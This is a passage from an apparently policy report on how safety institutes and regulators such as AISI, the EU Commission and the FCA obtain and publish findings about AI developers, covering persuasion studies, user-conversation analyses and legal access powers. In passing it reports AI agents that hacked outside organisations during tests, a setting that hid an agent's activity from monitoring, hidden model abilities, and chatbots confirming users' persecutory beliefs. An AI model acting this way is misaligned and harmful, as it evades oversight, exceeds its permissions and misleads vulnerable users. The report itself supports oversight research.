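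| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from one experiment, and the other leads come from an estimate that pools all three. The coached debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

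The AIs' advantage came mainly from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AIs to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much people's views changed, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

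In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AIs' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

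The six AI models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers do not explain in the main text how they got access to them, but all six are commercial models, so other researchers could run a similar study as paying customers.

Hackenburg and colleagues name a company's model more directly than AISI does in its short descriptions of its influence research. They chose Claude Opus 4.6 for the charity experiment because it had been the most persuasive model throughout. Anthropic may not have minded, since a persuasive model is also a capable one. A finding about accuracy could do more harm to a company's reputation. Some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders and others made far less accurate ones, but the main text does not name the inaccurate models and refers readers to a supplementary figure.

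AISI also limited what the researchers could release, without any developer having to request it. The team published the data behind their results and 24 example conversations, but AISI's policy does not allow staff to share other transcripts with third parties. Hackenburg and colleagues explain that transcripts often contain personal data, and that someone could use transcripts labelled with their effect on opinions to train more persuasive models.

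Public models also let AISI study slower effects. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, by AISI researcher Gausen, describes the team's work with nearly 100,000 participants. Over time, people sought more companionship from AI while enjoying it less, and they became most attached to AIs that sought a relationship to a moderate degree. Emotional conversations had no lasting benefit for people's wellbeing or social lives. Gausen suggested that training chatbots on users' short-term preferences may favour features that harm them later, a criticism of how the industry makes its products.

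### From persuasive ability to actual influence

The AIs in the persuasion study had instructions to change people's minds. A company's chatbot normally has no such instruction, so the results show what the models can do when directed to persuade. They do not show how much ChatGPT or Claude shifts the views of people who use it for recipes and homework.

Two critics doubt that AI has changed opinion much outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency could buy superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible, and finds no evidence of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion, and thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its hacking or mathematical ones.

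Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect might be smaller in ordinary life. Few people will hold a 14-minute political conversation with a chatbot unless they are paid, and the total effect may depend more on how many people an AI reaches than on how persuasive each conversation is.

The missing evidence is hard to interpret because developers hold many of the records that would settle the question. A political campaign that uses an AI to text voters might leave traces that journalists can find, but only a chatbot's developer can search millions of private conversations for signs that users changed their minds. An institute that relied on public models alone could therefore report a worrying ability but be unable to tell a minister whether it was affecting anyone.

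### What unreleased models add

Early access lets an institute warn a developer before launch, while the model is still easy to change. It may also help the institute find the cause of a problem. If a chatbot becomes more flattering late in training, a tester could find out when the change happened by comparing copies saved at several stages, whereas a customer sees only the finished product.

But pre-release testing suits hacking much better than human influence. A hacking test can produce a result in an afternoon, while people may take months to become dependent on a chatbot. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice treats 20 working days as enough for most evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

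Even a quick test of persuasion needs many people. In the study by AISI and Oxford, about 1,000 conversations with each group of human persuaders left a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points either way on the AIs' lead. Halving that margin would take about four times as many conversations. A new model might be only a point or two more persuasive than the last one, so a small study could easily miss the difference. An institute would also have to show a confidential model to thousands of strangers, any of whom could post its answers online, so a developer would have a good reason to refuse.

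Researchers can therefore wait until launch to study slow effects on users, though they lose some early warning. The exception is a model that the company does not release to the public, such as Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders could not test how it affects people without Anthropic's permission.

### What each level of access lets an evaluator conclude

Charnock and colleagues set out three levels of access for outside evaluators. Each level combines what an evaluator can do with the model, what the company discloses, and how long the evaluation lasts, and includes everything in the level before it.

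| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask questions, read the model's reasoning, and use versions without safety training or filters | Topics in the training data, and assertions about the company's own tests | Whether the model has obvious weaknesses |
| 2 | Train the model further, and see how likely it was to choose each word | How the company ran its tests | How capable the model is, with more confidence, and how well its safeguards resist targeted attacks |
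| 3 | Inspect and change the model's internal workings | Full reports and transcripts of internal tests, details of the training data, and rules on employees' access | Whether the company's reported results hold up, and whether the model hides abilities |

At the first level, an evaluator may have to accept the company's word. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, without having to show those results. At the third level, METR could have compared the two sets of results itself.

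Charnock and colleagues thought developers could already provide the second level without serious security risks. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried the third level's access to a closed commercial model's internal workings. They also warned that one kind of access cannot replace another. An evaluator with every training document may still miss a hidden behaviour that shows only in the model's internals, and an evaluator with full access but only three days may not have time to use it.

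The third level would help answer some questions about human influence. In the earlier invented example, a company knew from an experiment that training its chatbot to get users to return made them more reliant on it. An evaluator entitled to full internal test reports might find that experiment if the company counted it as a test.

None of the three levels includes records of real users' conversations or of what AI agents have done inside the company. Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for testing dangerous abilities, so the omission is reasonable. But a developer could give an institute the highest level of access and still disclose nothing about how its chatbot affects the people who use it.

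### Records of users' conversations

Anthropic has studied these effects using its own records. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, looking for ones that might lead people to believe false things, hand over moral judgements to the AI, or act against their own values.

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". The researchers did not read the conversations but received summaries of groups of similar ones. In a check, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of the human ratings.

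Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting a user's beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In some severe cases, Claude told users that it had "confirmed" their belief that relatives or government agents were persecuting them. In others, users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send its messages word for word.

Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. The team also found signs that harm had already happened. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice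 may not return to say so.

Even a small percentage of a chatbot's conversations can involve many people. Sharma and colleagues estimated that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of distorting users' beliefs. At the rates they found for harm that had already happened, about 48,000 conversations a day would show signs of false beliefs, and 18,000 would show signs that users had acted against their own values.

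Because severe cases are so rare, outsiders would struggle to repeat the study. Suppose AISI asked 1,000 volunteers to donate one conversation each. At a rate of 0.076%, it would expect to find 0.76 severe cases, and the chance of finding none at all would be

(1 − 0.00076)^1000 ≈ 0.47.

AISI would need about 130,000 conversations to collect 100 severe cases. It could ask each volunteer for hundreds of conversations, but people who believe the government is persecuting them are unlikely to send their chat history to a government institute. The developer already has the conversations of people who would never volunteer.

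Some of Anthropic's results were unwelcome for a company that sells a chatbot. Users gave a thumbs-up to the worrying conversations more often than to the average one, which suggests that a company could make the problem worse by training its chatbot to please people. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues were unsure of the cause and noted that the kinds of users who send feedback may have changed.

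Anthropic's staff ran the study with two outside co-authors, and the company chose to publish it. No institute had to risk its access to models to get these findings. The study is good evidence that a developer will sometimes publish unfavorable findings about its effect on users, but weak evidence about what other developers would do. People outside Anthropic also cannot tell whether it has kept less flattering studies private. The academics who studied Facebook faced a similar limit, because Meta's employees handled the raw data.

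Privacy also limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations. They could see that someone asked Claude to make a decision, but not whether that person had made their own decisions a year earlier. A study of growing dependence would have to follow the same people over time, which is harder to do without exposing their identities.

Developers could help an institute without handing over private conversations. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave their rating models, so AISI could ask OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to run the same analysis on their own chatbots and send only the totals. AISI would need some way to check that each company had run the analysis honestly. If a company declined, AISI could at least report that it had asked.

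The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) published plans for studying human influence rely mostly on evidence other than developers' usage data. *Our Research Agenda* says that AISI's human influence team mainly conducts surveys and laboratory studies with volunteers. It mentions analysing usage data with developers only in its section on criminal misuse. A separate team on societal resilience intends to track how people and businesses use AI through new data, interviews and case studies, and AISI's partnership with Microsoft covers research on societal resilience.

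Pre-deployment agreements may not cover conversation records, since a model has no user conversations to share before its release. An institute that wanted such records would have to negotiate separately with each developer, which would know that the most likely result was an embarrassing report. A regulator with statutory power to obtain information could demand the records.

### Records of AI use inside developers

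Human oversight depends on the people and procedures around an AI system as well as on the system itself. Suppose two developers use the same agent to write the same amount of code for their own products. At one, staff spend about 20 minutes checking each change, reject 15% of changes, and catch nine out of ten faults that the company plants as a test. At the other, staff spend 40 seconds on each change, reject 1%, and catch two out of ten. A test of the agent would give the same result for both companies, although only the first is in control of its code.

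To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs to see how long reviews took, what reviewers rejected, which alarms went off and how staff responded. Knowing who can stop an agent and whether anyone ever has would also help. A company's written rules would not be enough, because staff under pressure may ignore them. Even at Charnock and colleagues' third level, an evaluator would see rules on employees' access to systems but not logs of what employees and agents did.

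Internal access let METR find a setting inside Anthropic that hid an agent's activity from monitoring. This is the clearest example of what such access adds, because a customer could have used Claude for years without learning of the setting.

Public information is a poor substitute for developers' cooperation. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 AI agents that people and businesses can use. The developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 had no data from third-party tests. If companies disclose so little about the agents they sell, outsiders are unlikely to learn much about the ones companies use privately.

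The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to get around the lack of data on agents by studying the tools that people build for them, which let agents do things such as edit files or make payments. Its *How are AI Agents used?* analyses 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. The underlying paper, Stein (2026), suggests that governments could monitor published tools to spot risky uses, for example in financial transactions. This method needs no help from AI developers. It can show that more people are building payment tools, but not whether anyone checks the payments, and it would miss tools that a developer builds for its own staff and never publishes.

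An institute could also interview former employees, or current ones in confidence. They might say that reviewers feel rushed, but the company could dispute this, and without its records the institute would struggle to prove who was right.

### Harm that no single company's records would show

Some losses of human influence might not appear in tests of any one model. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile system. As AI gets better at work and at making culture, it would gradually replace people in the economy and other institutions. People would then have less power to make those institutions serve human values, because the institutions would need them less. Each step could make sense to the company or government that takes it. For example, a newspaper might use AI to write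 local news because it is cheaper, a council might use it to answer residents' complaints, and residents might use it to write the complaints. An evaluator could test every model involved and find nothing wrong, even though the residents and the council hardly dealt with each other any more.

Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is a theory about the future, and critics question its assumptions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines it alongside a similar one and observes that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. If progress stalled, or voters reacted early enough, people might stop losing power.

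Sharma and colleagues suggest how the changes they measured could contribute to it. People may have to compete with coworkers who use AI before they compete with AI that works alone. If those coworkers are faster but leave more judgements to the AI, their work could become the norm even where it reflects nobody's values very well.

Developers do not control most of the evidence on whether people are losing influence to AI. A government can survey workers, count jobs, and ask its own departments which decisions they have handed to AI. Developers' usage records would help explain the changes, but an institute could report a widespread loss of influence without them. It would not have to accuse any one company, which makes retaliation less likely.

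### Which studies a refusal would stop

How much an institute depends on a developer varies with what it could do if the developer refused to cooperate.

| Evidence | What an institute could do after a refusal | Dependence on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public models | Run the study as a paying customer | Weak |
| Unreleased models | Wait for the launch and lose the early warning | Moderate |
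| Records of users' conversations | Survey users or ask them to donate conversations, and miss many rare cases | Strong |
| Records of AI use inside a developer | Interview former staff and study published tools | Strongest |

If a developer responded to a study of its public chatbot by withholding its next model from AISI, the institute's security teams would lose access to that model because of the human influence team's report, and might press their colleagues to soften it. A university or another public body with no pre-release access to lose could publish the same study more freely. Having these bodies publish such studies would protect research like the persuasion experiments, which anyone can run on public models.

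Studies that depend on a company's own records would still need its cooperation. A university has no more right than AISI to read a developer's review logs, and a developer worried about what the logs would reveal could refuse both.

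## How regulators of AI and online platforms handle unwelcome findings

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the legal power to demand information from companies that make general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer that refuses to show its records risks a fine. Supporters of such powers want similar ones in Britain and the United States, so the Commission's record is an early test of whether they lead to published findings. By mid-October the Commission had told the public what it was asking developers about but had reported no results.

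### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's powers come from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its AI Office now enforces them.

The EU's AI Act covers a broader range of subjects than the American audit laws. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists "loss of control" and "harmful manipulation", alongside weapons and cyber attacks, among the large-scale risks that makers of the most advanced models must address. The Act's compulsory rules could therefore cover a chatbot that pushed millions of users towards one political party. Users' growing reliance on a chatbot is a harder case, because a company could argue that people who choose to ask for advice are not being manipulated.

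Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can start by requesting the records that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. In principle, this could include records of users' conversations or logs of how engineers review code written by AI agents, if the Commission can tie them to a legal duty. The Commission must state the purpose of each request, what the company has to supply and the deadline.

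The company's lawyers may answer for it. Defenders of voluntary access worry about this, since an engineer might have mentioned something that a lawyer would leave out. But the company remains responsible for an incomplete answer and can be fined for it. The company in the earlier example, which left an abandoned experiment out of its answer, would therefore risk a fine if the Commission learned of the experiment. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which makes such a discovery somewhat more likely.

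If documents are not enough, *Article 92* allows the European Commission to test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also open an evaluation to investigate a large-scale risk. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before enforcement began, sets out how extensive the access can be. This access includes much of what AISI has to negotiate for.

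| What a tester needs | AISI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | The developer decides | Can include a model's internals and everything the developer's own employees can use |
| Privacy of the tests | Asks the developer not to log its questions | Can require the developer to switch logging off |
| Time | The company's launch date can cut testing short | The Commission sets the deadline for access |
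| Speed of the connection | Whatever the developer provides | Can set minimum technical requirements |
| If the developer refuses | No legal penalty | A fine |

The fine for refusing access can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

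Because the maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's turnover, it is a smaller share of current sales for a company that is growing quickly. If sales tripled in a year, the maximum would be only 1% of the current year's turnover. A developer that expected a damaging finding about its chatbot to reduce sales by 5% might prefer to pay the fine, if the fine were the only consequence.

Refusal could have other consequences, however. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, with early signs that a developer has broken the law and a risk of serious damage, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. Losing European customers for a few months could cost the developer more than the fine.

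The procedure gives companies many opportunities to contest a decision. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each new step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. A chatbot could be several generations out of date before the public can read a final decision about it.

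### What it must keep secret

The EU AI Act's articles on requests, evaluations, corrective measures and fines do not oblige the Commission to publish what it learns. *Article 78*, the Act's confidentiality rule, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces unofficially, requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and the conduct of their investigations, with limited exceptions. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary and must delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission can still warn the public that a model is dangerous.

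Confidentiality may also help regulators' legal powers work. A company that expects its answers to be published has a strong reason to hide a bad result, while one that expects them to stay confidential loses much less by telling the truth. But a better-informed regulator could still tell the public less than an institute does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an institute obtains the evidence for an unwelcome finding half the time and publishes 60% of the findings it can support. The public then learns of 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the problems. If a regulator with legal powers obtains the evidence 90% of the time but publishes only a quarter of its findings, the public learns of 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5%. The regulator would have to publish at least a third of its findings to keep the public as well informed.

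A finding can also be lost when a regulator settles. If a developer offers to reduce a large-scale risk while it is still in talks with the AI Office, the Commission may make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This works well when the remedy is a better safeguard. But if the problem is that a chatbot shifts its users' political views, the company and the Commission would be deciding between themselves how much influence is acceptable.

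The Commission can pass confidential information to regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. AISI may not qualify because it is not a regulator, as British ministers have stressed since they founded it. If it doesn't, the share of material that could reach AISI in the earlier model of a separate regulator would be zero, and the EU's powers would not protect the institute from a developer's retaliation.

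The rules become more favourable to publication once the Commission opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. It still may not disclose business secrets as a rule, but the implementing regulation lets it challenge a company's claim that something is secret:

1. The Commission can require the company to mark what it considers confidential and justify each claim by a deadline.
2. The company may also have to supply a redacted version, with a short description of everything it removed.
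3. If the company does not do this, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.
4. If the Commission rejects a claim, or decides that an overriding interest justifies disclosure, it tells the company, which has a week to object.
5. If the company objects, the Commission may issue a reasoned decision and set a date for disclosure at least a week later.

Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo can tell readers about a redaction but cannot reverse it. In proceedings before the Commission, by contrast, the hypothetical company that redacted how much its training increased users' reliance would have to explain why the size of the effect, as opposed to the training method, was a business secret. The Commission would then decide whether it was.

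This power permits disclosure but does not require it, so a commissioner who preferred a quiet settlement could leave the figure unpublished. The process also does not cover routine document requests that never lead to proceedings.

### The first requests to developers

The European Commission has described a year of "technical compliance dialogues" before August 2026, in which developers discussed their handling of risks with the AI Office. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, notes that the AI Office still prefers to start with such talks and would turn to its formal powers if they did not resolve its concerns. So the EU also relies on cooperation, but both sides know that formal action can follow.

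The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It called each one a "Simple request for information" and asked developers of the most advanced models extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, had found the earlier supervision "very cooperative".

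Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests from the EU. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site Euractiv, describes the requests to more than 30 companies as mainly about copyright, and a separate set to selected developers of the most advanced models as about security and safety.

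That second set included questions about the access developers give to outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations. Those questions could help an institute that has no legal powers. A developer that cut off an evaluator after a critical report might have to explain itself to the Commission, so it would probably be more reluctant to do so. In the earlier model, the questions lower q, the chance of retaliation, even if the evaluator receives no confidential documents.

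The Commission did not say which developers it had questioned. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral, and none had replied by publication. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had not written to every developer because it had already been in close contact with some of them. Developers that cooperate may therefore avoid a formal demand, which gives them a reason to be open. For the same reason, the list of recipients, even if published, would be a poor guide to which models worried the Commission most.

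On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations that summer. According to the account of this report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission had not publicly confirmed which companies were involved.

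If Euronews is right, this is the best evidence so far that a legal power can obtain information that voluntary cooperation does not. Two companies with good reason to look helpful after an embarrassing incident still gave the regulator less than it thought it needed. This does not show that they were hiding anything, because the first batch of documents may have answered different questions. It is not yet known whether the formal requests produced more.

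The same case exposed a possible gap in the AI Act. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the Act's research exemption puts model testing outside the Commission's authority, and both incidents happened during tests. If the lawyers are right, the Commission would have the least power over what developers do with AI systems inside their own companies before release, which is also what an institute finds hardest to study without a developer's help.

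In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen listed the Commission's first subjects as security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Manipulation is within the Commission's remit, but it is not among the subjects reported so far, except perhaps under monitoring. The Commission does not depend on voluntary access, yet it started with hacking and escaped agents, where AISI and CAISI also concentrate their efforts. This suggests that the institutes neglect companies' influence over their users partly because other risks alarm governments more, and not only because they fear developers. Four months is a short time, though, and after a summer of break-ins any regulator would have put security first.

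### European and British access to Mythos

AISI published its results on Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, while the EU spent the next five months trying to get access to a Mythos model.

| Date | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | AISI tests Mythos Preview and publishes its findings | No access |
| May 2026 | | The Commission has held four or five meetings with Anthropic, without result |
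| June 2026 | AISI has tested Mythos 5 before its launch | Anthropic has offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA |
| 1 July 2026 | | ENISA still has no working access |
| September 2026 | Anthropic does not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release | ENISA is testing Mythos 5, but does not have 5.1 |

OpenAI was quicker to cooperate than Anthropic. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported in May that Anthropic had just declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA to discuss Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, warned that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* quoted Regnier as saying that talks with the two companies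 were "at different stages".

After Anthropic made an offer, the terms took time to settle. *Anthropic opens Mythos*, a heise online article citing the Financial Times, noted that one open question was how far the American company could see into EU systems when European bodies used its model. That is a reasonable concern for a government, and an example of how a tester can also cause delay.

Then the US government imposed an export ban, and on 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). ENISA began testing in September, which Regnier credited to "constructive engagement with Anthropic" (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). The agency did not get the newest version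 (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

Britain got access before the EU, although it had no legal powers. The EU had no powers it could enforce until August either, so for most of the period both governments depended on developers agreeing voluntarily. AISI had by then spent more than two years building relationships with developers and had a team that could test a model within days. The comparison shows the value of that expertise, but it is weak evidence about whether voluntary access works better than a law.

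The timing of ENISA's access is also ambiguous. Access came about five weeks after the Commission's powers took effect, so Anthropic may have agreed to avoid being compelled. The timing also fits the official account of patient talks, or a change in American export policy. Anthropic certainly knew that the Commission might compel it, because Regnier had made that threat in public.

ENISA's job is to protect European computer systems, so its access does not show that the Commission could obtain the same model to study persuasion. Regnier announced the testing but gave no results. AISI has told the public far more about Mythos than any European body has.

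Neither approach could overcome the American government, which stopped Mythos from reaching ENISA in the summer and later asked for new models to be kept from AISI. The Commission could have demanded access to Mythos under Article 92 if its powers had been in force during the export ban. But it must consider whether a fine is proportionate, and it would be hard to defend fining a company for obeying its own government.

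### A public investigation of Grok

The Commission has been more open when using its older powers over online platforms. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X, the social network, under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how such platforms deal with illegal content and other risks. The investigation concerns the chatbot Grok and began after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on X. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) cites the investigation as an example of the Commission using other digital laws to examine the risks of generative AI.

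European readers knew which company was under investigation and over which product, while the British minister would not say that month whether AISI had early access to the latest model from xAI, Grok's developer.

That openness is limited evidence. Opening an investigation is a public accusation, which a company may dislike as much as a finding, but it does not show what the company knew or whether it broke the law. The Grok images were on a public website, so the Commission had no secret to protect. A problem known only from a developer's files would be a better test of its openness. The EU has since banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026, so the public got a remedy for this kind of harm without waiting for a final decision on X.

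### Politics, staff and the choice of experts

Legal powers protect a regulator from developers, but the Commission is a political body. Virkkunen is the commissioner for "Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy", so she oversees the questioning of American companies and is also responsible for making Europe less dependent on them. The AI Office both polices AI and promotes its adoption. CAISI's reports since 2025 have concerned only Chinese models, and the Commission could similarly fall into criticising foreign developers. A critical report on Mistral, the leading French developer, would be better evidence of the Commission's independence than one on OpenAI.

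Politicians have already softened other parts of the AI Act. A package of amendments delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained while the package was still being negotiated. European governments could change those powers in the same way if they came to see them as a threat to growth or to relations with Washington.

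Outside scientists offer a partial check on the Commission. It has recruited a panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert it to a large-scale risk or ask it to demand information from a developer. Either step puts pressure on officials who might prefer to leave a company alone. But the Commission decides what to do next, and the experts have all signed declarations of confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. If officials ignored an alert about a chatbot's influence on voters, the public might never learn of the alert. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, so it has the Commission's attention on that subject at least.

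The Commission can appoint panel members directly to test models, but it must first examine their ties to industry, including any contract they have had with any AI developer over at least the previous year. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, sits on the panel, and Apollo signed its agreement with OpenAI in November. The rule does not automatically bar people with such ties. But the experts with the most experience inside the industry will often be the ones whose independence is in doubt, while those with no ties may never have tested an unreleased model.

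The AI Office also has few people for the work. In the spring of 2026, Agence Europe reported Virkkunen's figures showing that 40 of its 140 staff work on safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. Forty people cannot closely examine the answers of more than 30 companies while also testing new models every few weeks. They will have to choose, and slow effects on users' opinions will compete for their time with incidents such as an AI agent breaking into a network.

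## How regulators of finance, cars and aviation handle unwelcome findings

The European Commission has had enforceable powers over AI developers for only a few months. Regulators of banks, cars and aircraft have used theirs for much longer, so their track records are a better guide to what the public learns when officials can legally demand information. The relevant facts about each regulator are whether it can compel a company to answer, what it must keep secret, what it must publish, and what has become public in practice.

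### Reports that British financial firms must pay for

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how banks, insurers and investment firms treat their customers. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, a court can treat a firm and its directors as if in contempt of court if the firm fails without reasonable excuse to answer an FCA investigator. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives an investigator false information on an important point can go to prison for up to two years. An AI developer might accept a fine to avoid a damaging finding, but its directors would be less willing to do so if they were personally at risk.

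The FCA can also order a report on a firm from a "skilled person", an outside expert such as a consultancy. The FCA decides what the report covers and the firm pays. According to the FCA, it used this power in 31 cases in the 2025/26 financial year. The FCA chose the expert in five cases and the firm did in the other 26. The 19 reviews completed that year cost £47.6 million, an average of about £2.5 million each. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* lists another eight reports commissioned in the first quarter of 2026/27.

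Letting firms choose and pay their own examiners resembles the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat. The FCA has some protection against this because it sets the questions and can appoint the examiner itself. An AI regulator with the same power could order a company to pay for a study of whether its chatbot makes users dependent. The company could not exclude the subject, as a developer can when access is voluntary.

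### The secrecy rule and the Royal Bank of Scotland

The public may never see a skilled person's report. Section 348 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* generally bars the FCA from disclosing confidential information about a firm's affairs without the consent of whoever supplied it and, if different, whoever it concerns. The rule applies whether the firm volunteered the information or the FCA demanded it. It also binds skilled persons, other experts the FCA instructs, and former FCA employees, and breaking it is a crime.

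Apollo Research can publish reports on OpenAI because its contract allows it. The law requires a bank to answer the questions of a skilled person examining it, but the skilled person cannot publish the answers without consent.

The FCA may publish a summary if nobody could tell from it which firm the information is about. Concealing a firm's identity is easier in finance, which has many firms, than in AI, which has a handful of leading developers. A statement that "one popular chatbot became more persuasive after an update in June" would identify the company to anyone who follows the industry.

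The FCA's review of the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) shows how the secrecy rule can work against the public. In January 2014, after allegations that RBS had mistreated struggling small businesses, the FCA appointed the consultancy Promontory to investigate the bank's Global Restructuring Group. Promontory delivered its final report in September 2016. The FCA published a brief summary that November and a longer one in October 2017.

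The Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinise financial regulators, wanted to know whether the longer summary was fair. The FCA gave the full report to two advisers the committee had appointed. They compared the two texts and recommended changes to the summary's wording, which the FCA accepted. A similar comparison of AISI's private and published reports would show whether AISI had softened the published versions.

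On 7 February 2018 the committee's chair, Nicky Morgan, asked the FCA to publish the whole report, which had already been leaked. Andrew Bailey, then the FCA's chief executive, replied in the FCA's *RBS Global Restructuring Group (GRG)* (2018) that it was unlikely to be able to do so by the committee's deadline of 16 February. RBS and Promontory were no longer the obstacle, but the FCA still needed consent from others who had supplied information or were the subject of it, and had to let anyone criticised in the report respond first. Bailey had earlier argued that publishing such reviews could weaken supervision, because firms took part on the understanding that the reviews would stay private, according to Best Advice's *FCA refuses to publish RBS business customer report*.

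The MPs then used Parliament's power to demand documents, and the FCA sent them the report despite section 348. The MPs published it unredacted on 20 February (Mondo Visione, *Treasury Committee Publishes RBS-GRG Report*, 2018). Morgan said the restructuring group had put income for RBS, some of it from "made-up fees", ahead of its customers' health.

The full report became public 17 months after the FCA received it, and only because MPs, who knew it existed, overrode the secrecy rule. A parliamentary committee could do the same for a secret report on a chatbot, but it would first have to learn of the report.

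### The plan to name firms under investigation

Under its *ENFG 4 Publicity* (2025), the FCA also does not normally reveal whether it is investigating a firm or what it has found so far. It does so in exceptional circumstances, for instance to protect consumers or encourage witnesses to come forward.

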